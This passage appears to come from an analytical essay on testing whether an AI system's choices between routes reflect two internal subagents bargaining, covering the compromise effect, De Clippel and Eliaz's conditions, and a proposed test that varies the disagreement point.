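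The compromise effect also rules out one common kind of inconsistency, in which a randomly selected subagent takes control each time and picks its own favourite. In that case, adding the slower route can't make the middle route more likely, because any subagent that picks the middle route from all three would also pick it from the first two. If the AI chooses the middle route half the time from two options and nine times out of ten from three, it isn't just switching between subagents with fixed preferences.

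An agent's choices can contradict this model, unlike a model with unlimited selves. De Clippel and Eliaz list eight conditions that the choices satisfy if and only if two selves with fixed rankings could have produced them by fallback bargaining. Checking these conditions requires no information about what the selves want. For example, if an agent is torn between any two of the options a, b, c and d, and picks b from a, b and c, then b must be the compromise between a and c. But if it also picks d from a, b and d, and again from b, c and d, then d must lie between a and b and also between b and c. That is impossible if b lies between a and c, so no two selves bargaining this way could have made these choices. Choices that meet all eight conditions also determine the two rankings, apart from details that don't affect what the agent chooses.

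The test has to use many menus, preferably with unfamiliar options, because a language model might show the compromise effect by imitating the people whose text it learned from. Passing the test also wouldn't show whether the model contains two bargainers or one process that looks for middle options. Järviniemi and colleagues varied what the models knew but not which routes they could take, so their results don't settle the matter for Mythos 5.

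Changing the disagreement point would be a more direct check. Researchers could keep the available plans the same and change only what the system does if its conflict stays unresolved, for example from stopping to continuing with the faster route. A system with a fixed utility function would choose the same plan as before, and so would one that habitually picks the middle option. If subagents were bargaining under the Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the choice should generally shift in favour of the subagent whose fallback improved.
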